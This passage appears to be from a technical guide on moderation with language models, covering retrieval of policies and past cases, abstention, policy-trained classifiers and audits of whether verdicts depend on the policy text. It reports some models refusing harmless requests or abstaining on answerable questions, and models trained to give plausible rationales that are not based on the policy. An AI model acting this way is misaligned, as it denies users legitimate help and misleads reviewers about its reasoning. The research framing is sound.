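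Wang and colleagues then let the models decide when to look up a rule. Without further training, Qwen3-8B, a small model, handled 96.6% of harmful requests safely, up from 68.9% with no rules, but it also refused 22.7% of harmless requests, up from 5.1%. After training in when to consult the rules and how to apply them, it handled 99.0% of harmful requests safely and refused 4.3% of harmless ones. The model that judged these results had also supplied rewards during the training, so the scores may be somewhat flattering.

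### The whole policy, single clauses or past cases

For a policy that fits in the prompt, supplying all of it looks better than retrieving clauses, because retrieval might miss an exception and the full text slows processing only modestly. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests of Bluesky's policy, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 61 with the label definitions alone. The server can also cache a fixed text, which means storing its computations for the unchanging part of the prompt and reusing them for the next request. In one of Sun and Zhang's tests, caching cut the response time from 4.90 seconds to 0.30 with a fixed summary, but only from 1.49 seconds to 0.58 with retrieved text, which differs from one request to the next.

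A system can also retrieve past cases, which can show how moderators apply an ambiguous rule. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, *Class-RAG*, at Meta. Its library held 7,050 prompts for image generators, about half of them safe, each with a label and an explanation. For a new prompt, the system retrieved the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, and gave all four to a version of Llama 3 that they had trained for the task.

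Class-RAG can be updated quickly by adding examples to its library, without retraining. On a new dataset, adding 1,691 examples raised its score from 0.229 to 0.791 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The new examples came from the same sources as the test prompts, so a library that matches live traffic less closely would probably help less.

Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier changed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts, but on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. An operator could therefore easily make this classifier stricter by adding cases, but would struggle to make it more lenient, which a new exception usually requires.

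Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, avoid this by letting the cases decide. Their system, built at the social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote), works as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap describes the post in a fixed format, with its topic, its main claim and the most suspicious phrases quoted word for word.
2. An encoder turns the description into a vector, and the system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
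3. Each case votes for its own label, provided it is similar enough to the post. The required similarity varies by case and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies to vote, the post goes to a person.

Lu and colleagues tested this on posts about antagonism between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. They then introduced four exemption rules, which changed the correct label for 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. These are the averages over the four levels:

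| Method | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

The change barely hurt CaseLaw's performance, but someone first had to relabel the affected cases, about 8,000 of the 40,000 in the library if the changes were spread evenly. That is much more work than editing one sentence of a policy.

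Before the change, a general-purpose model that received the policy and no examples averaged only about 50% on both measures. Detailed rules did as well as typical examples in the Bluesky experiment, but that experiment had ten examples per label. CaseLaw had tens of thousands of expert labels from a single narrow subject, and it had to separate four degrees of risk, which are hard to define in words. A platform with a large, consistent archive of decisions on one subject has more to gain from using cases than a platform that has just written its rules.

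Sun and Zhang's main experiment also favours retrieved cases. They used 1,500 labelled examples from a live moderation system with 94 categories at its most detailed level. A verdict counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right category. Every prompt listed the categories, and some added notes from past work, such as expert rules and earlier mistakes:

| Notes added to the prompt | Accuracy | Response time |
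|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0.29 s |
| Random notes | 57.0% | 0.29 s |
| Short fixed summary | 69.4% | 0.30 s |
| 50 fixed notes | 63.1% | 0.41 s |
| 10 retrieved notes | 82.1% | 0.58 s |

The experiment used the small Qwen3-8B, but newer models benefited too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% without notes, 74.5% with the summary and 90.4% with retrieved notes. Much of Qwen's gain came from choosing the right subcategory, since its accuracy on the 16 broadest categories rose only from 79.8% to 89.8%. The experiment didn't test whether retrieved notes would beat a full written policy.

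Retrieved notes also raised the share of harmless inputs the model flagged, from 5.2% with the fixed summary to 7.1%. The increase was far larger on Bluesky, where the prompts paired similar violations with a fixed set of safe posts. Class-RAG also searches for similar safe examples, which may prevent some false alarms, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text search with learned representations of the policies. It represents each policy as a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix Uₚ, and each conversation as a vector z of length 1. The score ‖Uₚᵀz‖² measures how much of z lies along the directions for policy p. The system scores every policy, so a top-k cutoff can't exclude a relevant one. But the part of the system that reaches the final verdict receives only these scores, not the policy or the conversation.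 An exception in a policy therefore affects the verdict only if training has captured it in the directions.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

A search for a factual source can fail in a less obvious way, by finding passages on the right subject that don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if a plausible answer follows from the information in the passages. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

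Context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is wrong, as with the outdated daily limit in the pharmacy's leaflet. The test can therefore be used in a live system, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by hand, marking whether each passage gave sufficient context to answer its question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched theirs 93% of the time, so they used it to label about 1,450 questions from three standard datasets. More than half of the questions in one dataset lacked sufficient context. The researchers then sorted several models' answers into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

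When the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Supplying passages even made them abstain less:

| Model | Abstentions without passages | Abstentions with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is desirable, since the passages did answer many of the questions. Gemini's 100% is so extreme that the wording of the prompt probably contributed to it.

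The models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. They sometimes knew the answer from training, guessed between two options, or used the passages to fill a gap in what they knew. A system that abstains whenever context is insufficient would lose these answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score was low. Among the questions the models still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. The pharmacy might still prefer the stricter rule, because the leaflet doesn't support a dose that the chatbot remembered from training, even if the dose is correct.

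These models are now old, but more recent tests found similar errors. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models gave plausible but unsupported answers when the evidence was insufficient. Others abstained when they had enough information. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, abstained on about 12% of answerable questions.

Instructing a model to answer only from the supplied text can remove unsupported answers, but it can also stop the model from giving correct answers from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested such an instruction. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Without the passages or the instruction, it got 83.7% right. With the instruction and normally retrieved passages, it scored about six points lower than from memory, because it abstained whenever the search hadn't found the answer. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it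 replied that it didn't have enough information. Abstaining would be right for questions about doses, but it would make a general-purpose assistant much less useful.

Telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, according to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which summarises the results of *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026). That study tested the models on 1,000 questions with five passages each. In three versions of the test, all five, three or none of the passages came from sources relevant to the answer. In a fourth, the passages contained a false answer.

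For many real questions, the supplied passages give only part of the answer. If a customer asks for the daily limit and whether the tablets are safe with alcohol, the leaflet may cover only the limit. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies such questions, where the model should answer one part and decline the other. *CLADE* (2026) looks at passages that narrow the answer down without settling it. For instance, a passage might say that a tablet contains an opioid but not which one. Replying "an opioid" is then better than guessing the drug or refusing to answer.

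### How much text to supply, and in what order

Supplying more passages makes it more likely that the right one is in the prompt, but it also adds irrelevant text. In Sun and Zhang's moderation test, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one retrieved note to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with thirty. The 50 fixed notes in the table above did worse than the short summary, although they took up far more of the prompt. Random notes did better than no notes, so irrelevant text isn't always harmful. The model may have inferred from them how the system uses its categories.

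The best number of passages to supply, k, depends on the task. CaseLaw's results hardly changed beyond 16 cases, and Class-RAG's levelled off at about eight examples. Joren and colleagues found that extending the passages from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens barely increased the number of questions with sufficient context. An operator can choose k by raising it until scores on a set of labelled examples stop improving.

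Length alone doesn't explain these results. Bluesky's full policy was more than ten times as long as its label definitions and gave better verdicts, presumably because most of the added text helped the model decide. Irrelevant text can matter even in small amounts, and adding harmless documents to a request can change a safety classifier's verdict on it, as She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*

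Bousetouane cites work finding that earlier models used information less reliably when it was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near either end. It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest current models, but position still matters in some form, since moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed verdicts in Weng and colleagues' tests. The simplest precaution is to run the same cases with the passages in a different order and see which verdicts change.

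## Choosing a model to classify content under the policy

A general-purpose model can accept any policy, but running it on every post is expensive. A classifier with a fixed set of categories is faster and cheaper, but it has to be retrained whenever those categories change. As a compromise, several companies now offer smaller models that they have trained specifically to read a policy and apply it.

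Cost matters because platforms handle so many posts. Majumdar and colleagues paid about one cent a post to run Gemini 3.5 Flash with Bluesky's full policy. At that price, checking the 1.14 billion posts they collected over ten months would cost about $12 million.

### What training on policies adds

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a policy-conditioned classifier that anyone can download. It comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. OpenAI made it by further training its two general-purpose gpt-oss models to reason from a supplied policy to a label.

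In its main test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an input as correct only if the labels under all of them were right. It also measured F1 on two public datasets, its own moderation set from 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot. The results are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

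| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The comparison with gpt-oss is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the extra training, which added about 14 points for the larger model and 11 for the smaller one. This put both slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking. On the public sets, the training added only two to four points, perhaps because familiar categories like toxicity can be judged without reading the policy as closely.

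A model can score 46.3% and still get most policies right. If errors are independent, that score corresponds to about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used.

The same model recalls facts very poorly. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b answered 14.2% correctly and 82.2% incorrectly with no documents or web access. The original gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly, so the training that greatly improved its use of policies slightly worsened its recall. If the pharmacy adds a rule against overstating the daily limit, the prompt will need to include the current limit, because the classifier shouldn't be relied on to recall it.

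### When a fixed list of categories is enough

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks.

Fixed-taxonomy classifiers also do well when the operator's categories match the ones they were built for. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared many models on public safety datasets. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard, a fixed-taxonomy classifier with 8 billion weights, averaged an F1 of 0.85 on users' requests and 0.86 on chatbots' replies. GPT-5.1, a far more expensive general-purpose model, averaged 0.86 and 0.78. But fixed-taxonomy classifiers can do badly when the categories don't match, as Llama Guard 4's low scores on Bluesky posts show.

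Collecting labels for a new classifier takes a long time. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's policy staff start by labelling a few hundred examples. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. At 300 a week, 30,000 labels would take almost two years, and a rule change in the meantime could make many of them wrong. A dedicated classifier therefore makes most sense for a stable rule that applies to a lot of traffic.

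### Training on contradictory policies

A model can do well in training without learning to use the policy. If nearly every training policy bans threats, the model can score well by flagging threats and ignoring the policy text. The *CoPE* developers prevented this by training their model on policies that contradict one another:

1. They wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales.
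2. They made four versions of each, ranging from very lenient to very strict, in different words.
3. For some subjects, they also made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one protected group, and left the rest of the wording alone.
4. They labelled the same posts under every version.

Suppose a post breaks three of five versions of a policy. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer for all five, so it can be right at most 60% of the time.

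The developers trained Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model this way and tested it on posts and policy versions they had held back. The table gives F1 scores. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have no score where the subject was outside their categories.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech (public Ethos dataset) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
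| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

CoPE equalled or beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, though GPT-4o is now an old model. CoPE's lead was largest on its developers' own datasets, where the test policies came from the same process as the training policies. On Ethos, all four models were within two points of each other.

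CoPE was weakest on harassment, with a precision of 69% and a recall of 78%. The developers don't know whether their data was inconsistent or harassment is inherently harder to classify. It may be harder because it often depends on earlier messages and on how the people know each other, which a single post doesn't show. GPT-4o found only 17% of the harassment, though everything it flagged was a violation.

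CoPE takes less than 0.2 seconds per post on a data-centre GPU. Bluesky's 1.14 billion posts came to about 43 a second, so nine copies could keep up with average traffic even if each handled one post at a time. But the developers have tested it only on English text, and its classifications come without explanations.

### Training on a few hundred labels

An operator with its own labels can train a model to apply its policy. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce labelled examples. Liu and colleagues compared this method with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and verdicts, and training makes the better ones more likely. On three moderation tasks at Meta, reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised fine-tuning with tens of thousands.

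For each post, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward Rᵢ. The training algorithm then computes how much better or worse than the group it was:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the model writes four answers, and a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If three are correct, μ is 0.75 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. Training raises the probability of the correct answers and lowers that of the wrong one. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the post.

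This may explain why a few well-chosen examples were enough. Liu and colleagues sampled six answers from the model for each of 677 examples and found 61 where the answers differed. Training on those 61 alone gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set.

When only the correct label was rewarded, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it gave little more than a verdict. Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for following the output format, writing enough, and reasoning in a way that met a rubric based on the policy. On one task, this raised the F1 of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.61. The confidence intervals overlap (0.41–0.58 and 0.51–0.71), so the true gain could be much smaller.

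Reinforcement learning also made the model more consistent. On another task, it raised the accuracy of a single answer from 72% to 82%. Without reinforcement learning, taking the majority of 32 answers gave 77%, so voting achieves about half of the gain but takes 32 times as much computation.

Liu and colleagues didn't test whether their models still follow the policy after someone edits it. A model trained on only one policy could learn which posts to flag and stop using the policy's text. It would then need retraining after each policy change, as a fixed-taxonomy classifier does.

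### Policies with many rules

Most of these tests ask for one label under one policy. But a moderator may need to know every rule that a conversation breaks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested this with 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the model has to list all the rules that the conversation violates:

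- Level 0 has an average of 16.1 rules, which the model can judge separately. About half are distractors, which concern the right topic but don't apply to anything in the conversation.
- Level 1 has 28.7 rules. It adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter.
- Level 2 has 33.0 rules and expresses them in the terms of a fictional policy framework, so the model has to learn new concepts from the prompt.

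An answer counts as an exact match only if it includes every violated rule and no others. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

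Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first overall on a score that also gives credit for near misses. The scores leave out cases a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Gemini. A live system would have to send those cases to another model or a person. The benchmark dates from June 2026, and newer general-purpose models may do better.

An exact match becomes less likely as the list gets longer, even if the model judges each rule equally well. As an illustration, suppose that errors are independent and all rules are equally hard. A model with accuracy p on each rule then gets all n rules right with probability pⁿ. Working backwards from GPT-5.5's scores gives:

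| Level | Rules | Exact matches | Implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1 | 54.0% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 28.7 | 35.3% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.9% | 94.0% |

The length of the list alone could therefore explain the drop from level 0 to level 1, but not the drop to level 2, because 96.2% accuracy on each of 33 rules would give 28% exact matches, more than twice the actual figure.

Errors may not be independent, but another of Zhang and colleagues' measures allows a rough check. It is the number of errors (missed violations plus wrong flags) divided by the number of rules violated or flagged. For GPT-5.5 this gives 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8%. If half of the errors are wrong flags, the model made about 0.6, 1.0 and 2.5 errors per conversation, so its accuracy per rule was 96.3%, 96.4% and 92.5%. The first two accuracies agree with the illustration, but the third is lower, which suggests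 that errors cluster at level 2, perhaps because misunderstanding one invented concept affects several rules.

Other models did have trouble with the exceptions and conditions at level 1. By the same calculation, accuracy per rule falls between levels 0 and 1 from 96.1% to 94.4% for Grok and from 94.3% to 87.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

The benchmark is harder than most moderation work. Few real policies consist entirely of unfamiliar concepts, and a platform that only has to decide whether to remove a post doesn't need the full list of violations. Language models also wrote the policies and decided the correct answers by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they checked, but if even 1% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect model would exactly match only 72% of the 33-rule lists. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well people do on the task. Because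 the average conversation breaks about six rules, the scores are a poor guide to how often a model would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic, where violations are rare.

### Typical errors and the value of more reasoning

At level 0, the models mostly avoided the distractors. For many models, more than 90% of errors concerned rules that the conversation did settle, and a common cause was keyword matching. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes blamed the chatbot for a statement that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else.

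At level 1, exceptions caused the most errors for most models. A model would apply an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, overlooking details that ruled it out. The pharmacy's classifier might make this mistake with the reply "According to the leaflet, you can take 5,000 mg a day". The reply mentions the leaflet, but exception 4a covers only accurate quotations.

Conditional rules caused more of the errors at level 2. GPT-5.5 could apply a conditional rule written in ordinary language, but when the same rule used invented terms, it listed the rule itself as violated instead of using it to decide whether another rule was violated.

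More reasoning helped with these harder policies. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting made little difference at level 0, but raised the lenient score by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work through a task in steps, raised its exact matches at level 1 from 33.3% to 41.1% on a subset of the cases. At level 2, exact matches rose by only one point.

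### The whole policy or one rule at a time

An alternative is to ask about each rule separately and combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this too, again counting exact matches:

| Model | What it judged | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
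| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

At level 1, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard went from almost no exact matches to more than GPT-5.5 got with the whole policy. It could evidently apply most of the rules but couldn't handle all of them together. Other models trained to accept custom policies still did poorly. DynaGuard, for example, matched only 6.5% of cases at level 0 and almost none at the higher levels.

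Some of the improvement probably comes from how the researchers prepared the prompts. They had already gathered the relevant parts of the policy for each rule, so the model didn't have to find the exceptions itself. An operator would have to do the same, for instance by storing exception 4a with Rule 4.

Judging 33 rules separately also takes 33 requests. SingGuard, a policy-conditioned classifier from Ant Group, reduces the computation by checking the rules in parallel and processing the shared content only once.

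Judging each label separately creates more chances for a false alarm, which may be why Shieldstral flagged a third of the random Bluesky posts. Majumdar and colleagues ran it ten times on each post, once for each harmful label, and counted a violation if any score reached 0.5. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 4% per label would produce that result, since 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34. An operator who checks rules one by one should therefore set the thresholds using the combined verdict.

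### Labels, scores and cited rules

A label alone is enough for a system that removes posts automatically. A score also lets the operator adjust the threshold τ and send uncertain cases to human reviewers, but it doesn't explain the verdict. ShieldGemma, for example, gives a score without a reason, and Chance and Chang point out that this leaves it unclear which parts of a post led to the score.

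Scores are only useful if they separate clear cases from doubtful ones. Liu and colleagues found that models that reason first tend to give scores near 0 or 1. They got better scores from one model by having it give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the content, and then give a final verdict. On one task, this raised its recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59.

A newer kind of model returns scores without writing any text. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two of these, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Both models read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice from a list, with a probability for each option and a separate confidence value.

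On a text version of ModerationBench, with five similar past decisions in the prompt, Jev labelled 86.7% of posts correctly. Its confidence was at least 0.8 on 71.9% of posts, and it got 94.3% of those right. Out of 1,000 posts, an operator using that cutoff would handle 719 automatically, with about 41 errors, and send 281 to people. Jev would have got about 92 of those 281 wrong, so reviewers would see most of its errors. Laya was right on 66.0% of all posts and 63.4% of the ones it was confident about, so its confidence was no help in choosing which posts to review. Operators therefore need to test a cutoff on labelled examples before using it.

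The task is much harder if the model must also name the violated rule. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies and a set of test sentences. It flagged 98.2% of the violations but named the right policy for only 27.6% of them. Adding similar past decisions raised the share with the right policy to 54.3%. An operator who shows users the rule they broke would therefore show many users the wrong rule, even when removing the post was correct.

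A cited rule still gives a reviewer a starting point, but it may not be the reason for the model's verdict. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could lead a model to produce plausible explanations that supported the correct label but were not based on the policy. A person has to check whether the cited rule applies, although software can confirm that it exists.

### Saving the slow model for difficult cases

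Some classifiers can decide for themselves when to reason at length. SingGuard has three modes, which Bai and colleagues compared on 2,000 examples with changing policies:

| Mode | Time per example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 s | 72.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.67 s | 73.8% |
| Slow | 7.28 s | 74.2% |

In hybrid mode, the model first chooses "safe" or "unsafe" and computes its confidence from the probabilities of those two words:

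confidence = P(chosen label) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

If the model's confidence reaches a threshold, it stops there. Otherwise, it checks the policy rule by rule. The average times imply that it ran this check for fewer than one example in ten, yet the hybrid mode was almost as accurate as the slow one.

SingGuard scored only about two points higher with slow reasoning than in its fast mode, a far smaller gain than GPT-5.5 got from extra effort on the hardest SafePyramid policies. The SingGuard test used only a few rules per example, so there was less to work out. A newer model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), also accepts a custom policy and lets the operator turn reasoning on or off.

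For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might matter, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it under the full policy. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. Safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 20,000 are violations. A filter that passes on 98% of the violations and 5% of the harmless posts sends 68,600 posts to the slower model, 93% fewer than if there were no filter. If the slower model then finds 90% of the violations it receives, the system finds 88.2% of all violations. The filter's threshold should therefore be low, since the slower model can correct a false alarm but never receives the violations that the filter missed.

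A filter can also undo the main advantage of a policy-conditioned classifier, which is that the operator can add a rule to the policy in minutes. A fixed-taxonomy filter is still built to detect the old violations. If it treats posts that break the new rule as harmless, it will pass on only 5% of them, and the rest will never reach the slower model. To check for this, the operator can send a small random sample of all posts straight to the slower model and count the violations that the filter would have missed.

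## Testing whether the verdict depends on the policy text

A classifier can score well in both training and testing while ignoring the policy, because most policies ban things the model already associates with harm. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that editing the policy will change the classifier's verdicts.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from data protection. A rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps the data for 400. A classifier correctly flags the case, but it also flags the case after someone deletes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated one, apparently because the description sounds like a violation whatever the rule is.

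A classifier can score well on some test sets without using the policy. Sadhu and colleagues trained simple models on the word counts of each case, without the policy. They scored these models by AUROC, the probability that a random violation gets a higher score than a random permitted case (0.5 is chance). On DynaBench, a public benchmark of conversations with custom policies, the word-count models reached 0.98. Sadhu and colleagues checked seven public benchmarks and rejected four as evidence that a classifier uses the policy.

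A model can also rely on a label's name instead of its definition. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) compares two projects that record protests. One counts rallies in support of a person or cause as protests, and the other excludes them. A model that uses the everyday meaning of "protest" will label such a rally the same way for both projects, so it must be wrong for one of them. If such rallies are rare, these errors will barely lower its accuracy.

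### Five tests

A counterfactual policy test changes the policy, keeps the content fixed and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. The operator should first run the unchanged prompt several times, because some verdicts change for no reason. Weng and colleagues found that up to 6.8% of verdicts differed between identical runs, even with randomness turned down to zero. Only changes beyond that rate are evidence about the policy. The operator can then try five edits:

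1. Remove the whole policy. Accuracy should fall. If it doesn't, the model may be ignoring the policy, or the policy may simply agree with what the model learned in training. If it does, the model may only need some policy in the prompt before it will flag anything.
2. Remove only the rule that the content violates. The verdict should change to "no violation", provided no remaining rule covers the same content. A change shows that the rule mattered, though the model may have responded to the rule's subject without using what it forbids.
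3. Reorder the rules. The verdict should stay the same, unless the policy gives earlier rules priority. As with the test that uses two wordings of one policy, a model that ignores the policy will pass easily.
4. Swap the labels' names, so that the definition of "threat" now belongs to the label "spam". The answer should follow the definition. A failure may mean that the model ignores definitions, or only that a familiar name outweighs them.
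5. Judge the same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts. A model can't reliably get both right without using the policy, but it may get one wrong because it misunderstood the content.

Another approach is to write rules that no model can have learned, as Zhang and colleagues did with their invented policy frameworks.

### A worked audit

Suppose the pharmacy compares two classifiers on 200 chatbot replies, 100 of which break Rule 4 by stating a dose. Each classifier flags 90 of the violations. The pharmacy then reruns each classifier on the 90 violations it flagged, using edited policies. No other rule covers these replies. All the counts are invented.

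| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Permitted replies flagged, out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Verdicts that change with the same prompt, out of 90 | 2 | 2 |
| Verdicts that change without an unrelated rule, out of 90 | 3 | 3 |
| Verdicts that change without Rule 4, out of 90 | 81 | 18 |
| Flip rate without Rule 4 | 90% | 20% |

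The two classifiers are equally accurate, but only A's verdicts depend mainly on Rule 4. If the pharmacy repealed the rule, all 200 replies would be allowed. Assuming the other verdicts stayed the same, A would wrongly flag 19 replies (90.5% accuracy) and B would wrongly flag 82 (59% accuracy).

The flip rate depends heavily on its denominator. Dividing A's 81 changes by all 100 violations gives 81%, which counts the 10 violations A missed as failures to respond to the edit. One could also count every violation that A judges acceptable after the edit, including those 10, which gives 91%. A classifier that never flags anything would score 100% on this last measure.

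### Removing and reordering rules

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran the first three tests on several small models. They tried Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, with and without written reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to accept custom policies. Without a policy, all three setups almost stopped flagging violations, and their F1 scores fell from 27–57% to below 6%.

By that test, all three models use the policy. But when Li and colleagues removed only the violated rules, the verdict changed to "safe" in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B. DynaGuard seems to need a policy in the prompt, but often not the particular rule that the content breaks.

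Li and colleagues took these rates over the violating samples, but they don't specify whether they left out the samples a model had judged safe from the start. Their other results help to settle this. A model with accuracy A and F1 score F correctly flags this share of all samples:

F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

The 64% is most likely a share of the violations that Qwen3-4B had flagged, as in the pharmacy's audit. The F1 scores in the removal test match those on one of the paper's test sets, where Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 63.1% and an F1 of 26.9%. Together, these figures imply that it correctly flagged 6.8% of the samples. A smaller version of DynaGuard correctly flagged 23.0%, so at least 23.0% of the samples were violations, and Qwen3-4B caught fewer than a third of them. It therefore can't have changed its verdict on 64% of all violations. If the rate also included violations that Qwen3-4B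 had judged safe with the policy in the prompt, it should be above 70%, because the model had already missed more than 70% of violations.

On that reading, each rate covers a different set of samples. Qwen3-4B flagged so few violations that those it flagged may have been unusually clear. The fairest comparison is between Qwen3-4B with reasoning and DynaGuard-8B, which correctly flagged similar shares of the samples (21.5% and 18.4%) but had flip rates of 82% and 36%.

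Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training made DynaGuard worse at using a policy. That is plausible, but they didn't test the model DynaGuard's developers started from, so the gap could have other causes.

For the reordering test, they used another benchmark, GuardSet-X:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
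| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard lost the most accuracy, 7.4 points, although its verdicts were more consistent than those of two other models. Most of its changed verdicts must have gone from right to wrong. GuardReasoner changed its verdicts most often and became more accurate. An operator should therefore look at both the consistency and accuracy columns.

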